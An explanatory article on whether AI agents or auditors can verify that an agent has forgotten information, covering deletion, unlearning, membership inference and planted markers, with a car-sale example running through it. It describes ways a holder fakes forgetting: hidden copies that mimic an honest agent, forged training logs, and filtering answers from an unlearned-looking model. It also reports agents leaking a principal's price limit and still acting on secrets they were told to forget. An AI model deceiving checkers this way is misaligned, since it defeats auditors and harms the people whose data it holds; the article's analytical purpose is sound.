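# Can one AI agent verify that another has forgotten something?

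## What forgetting means for an AI agent, and what a checker can see

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. It reads messages, calls other software, keeps notes and acts on what it finds, so it handles a good deal of other people's information. Some companies that run agents promise to delete a record on request, or never to store it. Others promise to remove a piece of knowledge from a trained model. The person or agent who receives such a promise usually cannot inspect the machine that supposedly forgot. Working out what they can still check involves cryptography and law as much as machine learning.

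Suppose an agent is asking $15,000 for a used car, and the seller has privately told it to accept nothing under $12,000. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a benchmark for agents' loyalty to the people they act for, uses these figures in a test case that an agent fails if it reveals the minimum. In this example, the seller's agent reveals it to find out quickly whether a deal is possible. The buyer has only $11,000 to spend, so the deal fails, and the buyer's agent writes that it has forgotten the minimum. A month later, the buyer has more money and the car is still for sale. Before reopening talks, the seller's agent wants to know whether the buyer's agent still knows the minimum and will offer $12,000 and wait.

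An agent that discloses its limit can lose everything it would have gained by bargaining. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built a benchmark of 1,764 bargaining scenarios and measured the surplus an agent wins on a scale from 0 (a deal exactly at its limit) to 1 (the best terms a faithful agent could reach). A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence in which the agent stated its limit, the average fell to 0.00. The scripted opponent in these scenarios is harsher than today's language models. It offers exactly the disclosed limit and doesn't move, while they often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. Across 17 models, the share of episodes in which agents disclosed the limit ranged from 2% to 80%.

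An agent can also gain from forgetting if others believe it has forgotten. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a shopkeeper who meets the same customer on two days and does not know what the customer would pay (any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely). If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, a customer who buys then reveals a high value and faces a higher price on the second day. Some customers therefore hold back, and the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average, compared with 0.5 for a shopkeeper who credibly forgets. Schlegel and Sun note that such forgetting is hard to make credible, because a computational agent could keep a hidden copy unless some technology prevents it.

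In the car sale, the buyer's agent and whoever runs it are the *holder*, the party that received the information and claims to have forgotten it. The seller's agent is the *checker*.

### Where the figure can remain

The $12,000 arrived as text, and an ordinary agent system copies text into many places as it works.

- The context window is the text that the model reads each time it produces a reply. The figure sits there while the conversation lasts, and drops out when the session ends or newer text crowds it out.
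- External memory is the set of files or databases in which an agent keeps notes between sessions. A note might read "seller's floor: $12,000".
- Derived memories are things the agent made from an earlier record: a summary, a profile entry, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning so that the agent can find it again by similarity. "This seller will come down by a fifth" contains no price and gives the price away. To find such items later, the system needs a lineage, a record of which memories it made from which others.
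- Caches hold intermediate results, so that the model need not process the same opening text twice. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, may keep these for up to 24 hours on the machines that run its models.
- Logs record what passed through a system, for debugging or for catching misuse. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Some logs sit closer to home: Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes its session transcripts in plain text on the user's own machine and keeps them for 30 days unless the user changes the setting.
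- Backups are periodic copies of whole disks or databases, made in case of failure. Deleting the live record does nothing to last night's backup.
- Weights are the numbers inside a trained model, which carry what it learned in training. A conversation does not normally change them. If the buyer's company later trains a model on its negotiation transcripts, though, the figure's influence spreads over a great many weights and there is no row to delete.

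*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting state. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving that state and 66 with forgetting it. Much of the forgetting the survey describes edits one representation of a record and leaves the derived copies unchanged.

These places also belong to different parties. The buyer may control the notes, an AI company the caches and abuse logs, and a third firm some tool that the agent called during the talks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude data sent to outside tools from their retention promises. So when the buyer's agent writes that it has forgotten, the statement can cover at most what the agent can reach. The agent may be sincere about its notes while a log it can't access still holds the whole exchange.

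### Deletion, non-retention and unlearning

Deletion means removing stored records of the information. It happens at a specific time, which can be later than the user expects. For example, OpenAI removes objects from its older Assistants service 30 days after the customer deletes them.

Non-retention means never storing the information beyond the task for which the holder received it. The large AI companies sell this as "zero data retention", but their terms vary, so a checker has to ask what each company counts as retaining. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that the company keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. The arrangement doesn't cover several OpenAI services that store conversations, files or agents' state. Anthropic's *API and data retention*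 promises that no customer data stays in storage after the response is sent, except where the law or combating misuse requires it; if a session is flagged for a violation, the company may keep it for up to two years. Google keeps a 24-hour cache in working memory and counts this as compatible with zero retention because nothing is written to disk.

Non-retention makes safety monitoring harder, because some misuse shows up only across many interactions. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's alternative leaves the content on infrastructure the customer controls, or encrypts it with the customer's keys, and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal.

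Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Researchers use the word loosely, and in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two goals that it covers. One is to remove the influence of particular training examples, such as the transcript of the car negotiation, which they would call "untraining". The other is to remove a whole concept or behaviour, such as everything the model has learned about how this seller bargains, including from examples nobody listed. Keeping a promise to forget one conversation requires only untraining.

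### The never-exposed standard

Researchers tend to use the same standard for all of these promises. After forgetting, the holder should be indistinguishable from its *never-exposed counterpart*, an otherwise identical agent or model that never received the information.

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, gave a general version for anyone who collects data. They compare a real world, in which a user sends data and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world in which that user stays silent. The collector passes if its memory, taken jointly with its messages to everyone else, has the same or nearly the same probability distribution in both worlds. This covers derived data, which goes further than European data protection law as they read it. It also covers data passed to others, so a buyer's agent that has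 already told a third party the $12,000 figure fails, even if it cleans its own files thoroughly. The standard is strict enough to rule out some respectable methods, such as encrypting each record and throwing away the key at deletion. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) points out that the useless encrypted block still takes up space, and its size shows that something was there.

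In machine learning the usual formula comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. Write $F$ for what an observer finds on examining the holder after it has forgotten, and $N$ for what the same observer would find in the never-exposed counterpart. The standard holds if, for every set $S$ of possible findings,

$$\Pr[F \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[N \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[N \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[F \in S] + \delta.$$

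The two small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set how far the two distributions may differ. $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a little slack beyond that. With both at zero, the distributions must match exactly. Suppose a buyer's agent that was never exposed to the figure would open at exactly $12,000 in 2% of negotiations, and take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$. Then an agent that claims to have forgotten the figure must open at $12,000 in roughly 1.7% to 2.3% of negotiations. If it does so half the time, it has plainly kept the figure. If it never does so, it also fails, because it must have kept some trace of the figure to avoid it.

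The comparison has to be between distributions because both sides can vary. Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives different weights, and an agent may make different offers on different runs. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that a model retrained without certain examples may still get some of them right by generalising from the rest. Similarly, a buyer's agent that has forgotten the $12,000 figure might still guess it from the asking price and the age of the car, so one correct guess proves very little. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) turns the standard into a security game, in which an adversary tries to tell the unlearned model from a control model.

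In practice, the counterpart usually does not exist and has to be built, which for a model means retraining from scratch without the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get the same exact result with less computation, by training separate sub-models on separate portions of the data from the start. A deletion then requires retraining only the affected sub-model. Most methods only approximate the exact result.

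Two weaker claims are often used in place of the standard. The more common one is that the holder no longer answers questions about the information. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) lists ways to do this without removing anything: training the model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain phrases, overwriting a fact with a false one, or filtering the output. A model that always refuses can get a perfect score on a forgetting test that counts correct answers, even though a model that had never seen the information would guess instead of refusing. The buyer's agent could reply "I have no record of your minimum" every time and still open with an offer of $12,000.

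The other weaker claim is that the record is gone. This can be true while the figure remains in something the agent made from it. The audit *FORGETMENOT* (2026), for example, found that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot disclosed user attributes absent from their visible memory. Even a precise edit can leave a detectable trace. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, excluded a conversation's stored entries from a language model's working memory and confirmed that the result almost perfectly matched an independent recalculation on the remaining entries. For some records, an attack could still detect that the memory had once held them. Later entries may also contain information from the deleted exchange, which could be removed only by rebuilding the memory from the conversation without that exchange.

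### Faulty holders and dishonest ones

A faulty holder tries to forget but fails, perhaps because it deleted the note but missed the summary, or because its unlearning method only suppressed the answer. A dishonest holder deliberately keeps the information and claims to have forgotten it. Most of the technical literature on deletion addresses faulty holders. Garg and colleagues assume an honest collector that wants to know whether its own procedures work. They note that proving deletion to a user is impossible in general because a malicious collector could always make secret copies, though they allow for exceptions under limits on storage or with quantum data.

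Evidence that is useful against a careless holder can be almost useless against a dishonest one. A search of the buyer's agent's notes will find a summary that the agent overlooked, but a dishonest company would hand over clean notes and keep the transcript on another server. Xue and colleagues warn that providers can show auditors only the favourable results, and that some checks have flaws that let a provider pass while keeping the data. The holder has to include whoever runs the agent, because the agent may truthfully report that its notes are empty while the company behind it holds the log.

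### What the checker has to go on

Often the checker can see only the other agent's answers. The seller's agent can ask about the figure, rephrase the question, or come back under another name and watch the opening bid. Xue and colleagues call such checks behavioural. They are easy to run, but the seller's agent typically gets one conversation with one holder and has no counterpart for comparison. It also needs some sign that the holder ever stored the fact. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) addresses this by asking the same question in versions of a conversation with and without the request to forget, so that an agent that never stored the fact isn't credited with forgetting it.

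A checker with access to weights or storage can look for traces that never appear in answers. This kind of inspection suits a regulator or a hired auditor better than a rival in a negotiation, since few buyers would open their files to the seller. The checker can also inspect only the files and models that the holder presents.

A proof is mathematical evidence that the holder ran a stated procedure on stated data. It can let the checker verify this without seeing the data. It covers only that procedure and that data, so a proof about one database doesn't show whether backups still hold the information.

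A *trusted execution environment* is sealed hardware that runs a program so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter it. It can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program it is running. The seller's agent would have to insist on both before naming its price, because sealed hardware cannot protect a price that an ordinary machine has already received.

Six views compete on how much assurance the seller's agent can get from all this:

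- No check can rule out a kept copy, because copying a number leaves no mark on the original.
- Questioning can test the claim, if the checker asks well enough and knows how a never-exposed agent would answer.
- The holder should prove that it carried out the deletion, so that the checker need not take its word.
- Agents should open secrets only inside sealed hardware, which erases them when the task ends.
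- Physics can certify erasure, through limits on how much a machine can store or through quantum states that nobody can copy.
- Law and penalties must do the work, since verification will always leave some room to cheat.

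## The view that no check can rule out a kept copy

Sceptics about verification make two arguments. First, a checker with evidence that one copy of some stored information is gone still doesn't know whether other copies exist. Second, training a model with a certain example can produce the same weights as training it without that example, so even a full inspection of the weights may not show whether the model learned from it.

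### Hiding a copy and imitating an honest agent

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) explains the copying problem with a safe. Alice locks a message in a safe and gives Bob the safe without the key. If Bob returns the safe unopened, Alice knows that he will never read the message, even if he gets the key later. An encrypted digital message gives her no such assurance, because Bob can copy it before he deletes it and decrypt the copy once he has the key. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (Kundu and Tan, 2022) concludes that a deletion certificate for ordinary data can convince Alice only that Bob has deleted one copy. In the car sale, the buyer's agent doesn't need a key, because it has already read the $12,000 figure.

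Even clever questions can't expose the copy. Suppose there are two buyer's agents, one honest and one a hoarder. The honest agent deletes the figure from everything it can reach, then answers the seller's agent from what remains. The hoarder first writes the figure to a disk that the seller's agent can't examine. It then runs exactly the same program as the honest agent, including the deletion, and doesn't touch the disk until the questioning is over. In this simulation argument, both agents give the same answers with the same probabilities, so any rule for judging those answers accepts both equally often. For example, if the seller's agent accepts 99% of honest agents, it also accepts 99% of hoarders.

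The imitation doesn't have to be perfect. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, prove a bound for any checker that sees only outputs, even one that chooses each question in light of the earlier answers. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the most by which the two agents' probabilities for any set of answers to question $t$ can differ. After $T$ questions,

$$\left|\Pr[\text{accept honest}] - \Pr[\text{accept hoarder}]\right| \le 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

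With 50 questions and a difference of at most 0.001 on each, the two acceptance rates are less than five percentage points apart. If the imitation is exact, every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero and asking more questions doesn't help.

Because an agent is software, its operator can also copy all of it. The operator saves a copy before the deletion, lets the seller's agent question the version that has forgotten, and restarts the saved copy afterwards. The version being questioned answers sincerely, so even a perfect lie detector would detect no lie.

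Questions can still catch agents that retain information without hiding it. Suppose that of 100 agents that claim to have forgotten something, 70 have forgotten it, 20 tried and failed, and 10 keep a hidden copy. A test that catches every failed attempt and passes everyone else leaves 80 agents, 70 of which have forgotten. The checker's confidence that a remaining agent has forgotten therefore rises from 70% to 87.5%. Further questions can't raise it if the 10 agents with hidden copies answer exactly as agents that have forgotten would.

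To profit from the copy, the hoarder has to stop imitating an agent that has forgotten at some point. When talks reopen, it might offer exactly $12,000 and wait. A seller's agent would notice the pattern across hundreds of such negotiations, but it usually sees only one. The hoarder can also use the figure where the seller's agent never looks, for example to decide whether reopening talks is worthwhile, or to tip off another buyer.

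### The same weights with and without an example

Now suppose that the buyer's company has trained a model on its negotiations, and a checker may examine the weights. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that examining them isn't enough either, because of how training works. At each step, the program takes a small batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which gives the direction in which changing the weights increases the error fastest, and how fast. It averages these gradients and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Only the average affects the weights, and different batches can have the same average.

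A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show this. The weight is the model's guess at a seller's minimum, in thousands of dollars. The error on a training example $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$, so the gradient is $w-x$. The weight starts at 10, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the average gradient.

| Minimums in the batch | Gradients | Average gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 16 | −2 and −6 | −4 | 10.4 |
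| 13 and 15 | −3 and −5 | −4 | 10.4 |

Only the batch of 12 and 16 contains the figure from the car sale, but an inspector who finds a weight of 10.4 can't tell which batch the company used.

This is a problem for a common definition, under which a model has unlearned an example if training without that example could have produced its weights. The company in this case could satisfy that definition by leaving the weight unchanged at 10.4 and pointing out that 13 and 15 lead to the same weight.

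A training log alone can't verify forgetting. The log records the weights at each step and the batch that produced the next step, so an auditor can recompute any step and check it. But a dishonest company can replace a recorded batch with another that produces the same result, just as 13 and 15 have the same average as 12 and 16. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They compare the log to an album of photographs taken while someone builds a Lego castle. A thief who stole the castle would have to rebuild it to produce a convincing album, but the builder would only need to retouch a few of the existing photographs.

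Real models have far more than one weight, and a forged batch has to match the original on all of them at once. Thudi and colleagues show that large batches make a close match likely. If the examples come independently from the same source, the average gradient $\bar g$ of a batch of $b$ examples clusters around a common mean $\mu$:

$$\Pr\left[\lVert \bar g-\mu\rVert \ge \varepsilon\right] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2},$$

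where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of a single example's gradient. Take $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With batches of 10,000, the chance that an average lands 0.1 or more from the mean is at most 1%. Two unrelated batches will therefore be within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time. As batches grow, the probability of a match approaches one for any tolerance above zero.

How much this helps a dishonest company depends on how exact the match must be. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, prove that in a fully connected network, a basic type of neural network, two different single examples never have the same gradient. Likewise, in the one-weight model, a gradient of −2 from a batch of one can only come from 12. For larger batches, they prove that infinitely many other batches with exactly the same gradient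 can exist, but these may contain impossible values, such as pixels brighter than an image format allows. They conjecture that finding a matching batch of valid data is computationally infeasible.

Existing forging methods therefore produce only approximate matches, which a careful auditor can often detect. Recomputing even a genuine training step gives slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Suliman and colleagues found that when a forger replaced a whole batch, the mismatch was usually at least 10,000 times larger than these rounding errors, though closer to 100 times larger in one low-precision number format. When the forger replaced only one example in a batch of 100, the mismatch in that format was sometimes no larger than the rounding errors. The auditor also has to know how large the rounding errors can be. For a small digit-recognition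 model, recomputing on the same type of graphics card gave errors of about $10^{-8}$, but switching cards could raise them to $10^{-6}$. An auditor who allowed only the smaller error would reject an honest company that had trained on different hardware.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) are more optimistic about detection in *The Measure of Deception*. They prove, under mild conditions, that the volume of data points whose gradients fall within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of a target shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of values in a data point and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model's gradients. If $d$ is 10 and $r$ is 2, a tolerance ten times tighter makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. A forger would thus need very unusual data, which an auditor could look for. This is compatible with the result of Thudi and colleagues, because they let the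 batch grow at a fixed tolerance, while Dixit and colleagues shrink the tolerance for a fixed batch.

All of this detection relies on a log. A checker who has only the final weights has no steps to recompute. Still, two histories that could have produced the same weights aren't necessarily equally likely. If a model recites a long private transcript word for word, an auditor can reasonably conclude that it trained on that transcript, even though other data might in principle have had the same effect. Evidence that a model has forgotten is harder to get, because a model that doesn't recite the transcript may still have learned from it. Even an honest company can't use its weights to prove that it removed the example.

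Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning only makes sense as a claim about the procedure a company followed, and that the procedure must be open to outside audit. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, accept this and have the company prove that it ran an agreed procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against forged batches. But a proof about training doesn't show that the company erased the training data. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat secure erasure as a separate and difficult problem. They also leave out the case in which a company adds the deleted example back under another user's identity, which it could do if it had kept the transcript on a spare disk.

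### What the copying argument assumes

The copying argument holds only under four assumptions. Each of the more hopeful views rejects at least one of them.

- The holder has private storage. The hoarder needs somewhere to put the figure that the checker can't examine or force it to overwrite. A checker who knows how much memory a device has can demand that the device fill all of it with new data, which leaves no room for the old. Storage elsewhere defeats this test. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, note that most such protocols assume the device is cut off from outside help. Theirs allow a helper if communication with it is slow enough.
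- Nobody inspects the machine. The checker sees only what the holder chooses to send. Sealed hardware removes this assumption by attesting which program handles the secret, and a proof of procedure removes it for one particular computation. Zhou and colleagues remove it for a model by comparing its internal activity before and after unlearning. However, a company could submit a properly unlearned model and keep the original.
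- The data is classical, meaning that it consists of ordinary bits that anyone who holds them can copy. In general, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and Broadbent and Islam use this to build a deletion certificate that does rule out a second copy. It works only if Bob produces the certificate before he gets the key. Once he has read the message, he can write it down like anything else.
- The holder is willing to deceive. Questioning works best on holders that are merely careless, and legal penalties aim to make deception too costly. Without either, a checker has to plan for a very capable opponent. Xue and colleagues describe a dishonest provider that can manipulate the training data, alter the audit logs and adjust the final model until it passes.

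The argument fails if any one of its assumptions is false, but that assumption must be false everywhere the information has gone. In the car sale, the buyer's company already has the figure, so it is too late for sealed hardware or quantum encryption to help. A memory test of one device or a proof about one database would not cover the company's other computers. The seller's agent can only ask questions, which can catch a careless buyer, and rely on any penalties that would deter a dishonest one.

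### Disclosing less

Sceptics advise giving away less information in the first place. Garg and colleagues mention that one way people can protect themselves is to stay offline or hide information from anyone likely to collect it. They add that this is often undesirable or impossible because many services need the information to work, as when a navigation service needs a destination to give directions.

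The seller's agent had an easier choice because it wanted to know whether a deal was possible, and it could have found out by asking for the buyer's best offer. Turning down $11,000 would have revealed only that the minimum was higher. But several such answers together can reveal the minimum itself. Suppose the buyer's agent knows that the minimum is one of the 50 multiples of $100 from $10,100 to $15,000. If the seller's agent truthfully answers whether each proposed price is enough, six well-chosen questions will reveal the exact figure. To keep its minimum secret, the seller's agent also has to limit how many of these questions it answers.

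For stored files, *Combining Usability and Privacy Protection in Free-Access Public Cloud Storage Servers* (2016) recommends that users encrypt the data themselves and destroy the key when they want the data gone. Cloud companies may hold several copies of a file, and users don't know how many or where, but none of the copies is readable without the key.

Encryption suits storage better than negotiation, where the other agent normally has to read a figure to use it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but the server still has the encrypted data afterwards, as Poremba points out in *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022). Someone may break the encryption years later, which matters for data such as medical records and government secrets.

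The owner of a leaked secret can sometimes make the copy worthless by changing the secret. This is easy with a password and impossible with a medical history. The seller can set a new minimum before talks reopen, but the old figure will still be a good guide if it reflected what the car is worth to the seller.

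## The view that forgetting can be tested by questioning

Questioning is useful even if no question will expose a well-hidden copy, because it can catch a faulty holder that isn't hiding anything. The holder only has to answer, so behavioural tests suit commercial models that outsiders can only query, as Xue and colleagues point out. These tests also take few resources to run.

Their survey covers many such tests, which differ in what the checker looks for and how much of the model it needs to see.

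| Test | What the checker looks for | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | A response that only the marked data would have taught | Usually answers only |
| Adversarial example | The old response to slightly altered versions of the data | The weights |
| Membership inference | Signs that the data is familiar to the model | Usually answers only |
| Data reconstruction | Pieces of the data that it can rebuild from the model | Answers or weights, depending on the method |
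| Task quality | Good performance on the supposedly forgotten data | Answers only |
| Relearning time | A quick return to good performance with further training | Answers, and a way to train the model further |
| Sensitivity | How strongly the weights respond to the data | The weights |

None of these tests offers a formal guarantee, and Xue and colleagues rate the accuracy of all of them as unreliable. Results can change with a model's design or training settings, for reasons unrelated to forgetting. The tests also tend to work best on unusual examples, which models are most likely to memorise, so they are more likely to miss a failure to forget something ordinary, such as the price of a used car.

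### Planted markers

A data owner who may later ask for deletion can prepare by hiding a distinctive pattern in the data before handing it over. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, adapted this idea from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker slips altered examples into a model's training data so that a secret trigger later produces an answer of the attacker's choice. For a model that sorts news articles into four topics, their test works as follows:

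1. The owner picks four random words as a trigger and one topic as the target answer. In some of its articles, it overwrites four of the last 15 words with the trigger and labels the article with the target topic, whatever the article is about.
2. The company trains its model on the data. The owner sends new articles containing the trigger and counts how often the model answers with the target topic, to confirm that the marker works.
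3. The owner asks the company to delete its data, then sends more articles with the trigger. If the company has complied, the target topic should come up about as often as it would by accident.

The owner can measure that accidental rate by trying the trigger before handing over any data, or by trying a different trigger that the model has never seen.

Suppose the marked response appears 10% of the time after deletion and 80% of the time if the company kept the data. The owner asks ten questions and concludes that the company kept the data if at least four of the answers are marked. The binomial formula gives the chance of accusing a company that complied (a false alarm) and of clearing one that didn't (a miss):

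$$\Pr[\text{false alarm}] = \sum_{k=4}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{10-k} \approx 1.3\%,$$

$$\Pr[\text{miss}] = \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{10-k} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Moving the cut-off trades one error for the other.

| Marked answers needed to accuse | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Asking more questions can reduce both error rates. With 30 questions, Sommer and colleagues got both below 0.1% on four image datasets and one dataset of news articles, when the owners had marked half of their own data. For the news articles, the marked response appeared 96% of the time if the company kept the data and 26% of the time otherwise, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. They also tested the method on a company that was removing markers with one of the best defences of the time. For a model that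 recognises handwritten characters, the defence cut the rate of marked responses from 96% to 67%, still far above the accidental rate of about 10%. At that rate, 30 questions would have missed fewer than one such company in 10,000.

To use this method, the data owner needs at least a few tens of examples and has to alter them before the company receives them. The owner also has to hide its identity when it questions the model, because a company that recognised it could answer from a separate model trained on everyone else's data. A dealership whose agent negotiates every day might manage this if buyers' companies train on the transcripts, but the private seller, who mentioned $12,000 once, could not. The test covers only the model that the owner questions, not the company's stored files.

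Markers also have a drawback for the company, since adding them is a form of tampering with its model. *TruVRF* (2024) objects that markers raise security concerns and that companies may be able to remove them. Xue and colleagues describe a variant, DuplexGuard, that partly answers the second objection. The marked response appears only after the company has removed the data, so a company that suppressed all marked responses would fail the test.

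### Membership inference

Most people don't mark their data in advance, but a checker can use membership inference to estimate whether a model trained on unmarked data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and training on a passage tends to raise the probabilities of the words in it. The checker averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the passage. If the average is unusually high, the model probably trained on the passage, and if the company claims to have removed it, the removal probably failed.

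It is hard to decide what counts as unusually high, because any competent model will give a high probability to a cliché. The most thorough methods train many reference models, some with the passage and some without, and check which group the tested model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to find out how well this can work. They scored the method by the chance that a passage from the training data looks more familiar than one from outside it, which is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Under normal training conditions the score stayed below 0.7, even with 128 reference models. It rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model was trained on each passage twice instead of once.

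Few checkers have the resources to use 128 reference models. The method in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) needs only one existing reference model and runs each passage once through each of two models, compared with about 42 runs for an earlier method. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that someone attacking a model's privacy wants membership inference to succeed, while someone evaluating unlearning hopes it will fail. A poor test fails whether or not the model has forgotten, so it can make the company's unlearning look more successful than it was. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that, for every unlearning method tested, a test with a separate decision rule for each example detected much more remaining information than a simpler test.

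The clearest measurement comes from a model with a real counterpart that was not exposed to the same documents. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, with enough detail for outsiders to repeat its training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran a late stage of that training on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chose one from each pair at random, and replaced some of the original training data with the chosen documents. The institute's own model was not trained on those documents at this stage, but was otherwise trained on the same data in the same order.

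Even with this ideal reference, the main test detected only 3.8% of the documents that the new model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents. A company that ignored a request to delete one such document would therefore pass about 96% of the time. A checker who began 50% sure the company had ignored the request would be 79% sure if the test flagged the document and 49.3% sure if it didn't. A refined statistic with separate thresholds for each type of document raised the detection rate to 31.4%. Tests without a reference model did little better than guessing.

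Collections are much easier to test than single documents, because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% false alarm rate. They needed 14 pairs with a more realistic reference model, trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with a public version of the model from before this training stage. A newspaper could use such a test for its archive, but a person who wants one letter forgotten would learn little from it.

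The newspaper would also need similar articles that the company never had, for comparison. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into a model's training data, the model also assigned higher probability to similar papers they had left out. Being in the training data raised a paper's probability further, but by less than this general rise. A checker who looked only for a rise would have wrongly concluded that the model had trained on the papers that were left out.

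These tests don't help the seller's agent much, because most of them require the probabilities a model assigns to words, and the buyer's agent sends only text.

### Comparison with a never-exposed counterpart

A counterpart is fairly easy to build for an agent whose weights haven't changed. The checker starts the same program again and gives it the same history without the secret. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) did this for 200 invented secrets in *AfterDeleteBench*. The counterparts produced none of the secrets, so an agent that produced one it had supposedly forgotten was very unlikely to have guessed it.

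Comparing an agent with a counterpart can also reveal information that the agent uses but never mentions. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave agents a preference against one of two nearly equivalent service providers and later withdrew it. Counterparts that had never received the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time, by chance or habit. Agents that had only been told to forget the preference never mentioned it, so a search of their replies would have found no trace of it, but they avoided the provider every time.

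The opening bid in the car sale is a test of this kind. If the buyer's agent is a commercial product, the seller's agent could hire the same product, describe the car without giving the minimum, and record what it offers. Suppose these fresh agents open at exactly $12,000 in 2% of trials, and an agent that remembered the figure would do so half the time. If the seller's agent initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the buyer's agent remembers, an opening bid of $12,000 should raise that to 91%, and any other bid should lower it to 18%. The comparison is approximate, because the seller's agent doesn't know the real buyer's instructions or budget.

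Companies that unlearn data sometimes offer a weaker comparison, between the model before and after unlearning. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) argue that a company owes the user some evidence of deletion, and propose that it measure how much unlearning lowers the probability the model assigns to the user's data. They tested eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: providing this evidence, making the model forget the data, preserving its other abilities, and hiding from outsiders that something was removed. None met all four.

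Their solution shows that such evidence can fall far short of the never-exposed standard. When the drop in probability is too small, they train the model further to make the drop larger. The company then drafts its answers with the *original* model and discards any draft that the audit would flag. It can therefore show the user a large drop while still using the model that learned the data, with a filter on its answers. The company also calculates the evidence itself, so the user has to trust its figures.

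### What a clean result proves

Suppose a checker asks for a secret in 200 independent trials and never gets it. The true rate of disclosure could still be above zero. If it were $r$, the chance of 200 clean trials would be $(1-r)^{200}$, and this falls to 5% when

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%.$$

The checker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent discloses the secret less than about 1.5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a disclosure approximates this bound, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Even a small rate matters if someone can keep asking, because at 1.5% per question, 100 questions would give a 78% chance of getting the secret at least once.

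The trials have to be independent. Many models can run in a mode that always gives the same answer to the same input, and asking a model in that mode one question 200 times amounts to a single trial.

The bound also applies only to the kind of question the checker asked. In one set of tasks, Yao and colleagues found that agents instructed to forget a secret never revealed it during ordinary work, which didn't require it. When they put six different questions to agents in the same state, every agent revealed the secret in response to at least one, and asking "what were you told to forget?" was often enough.

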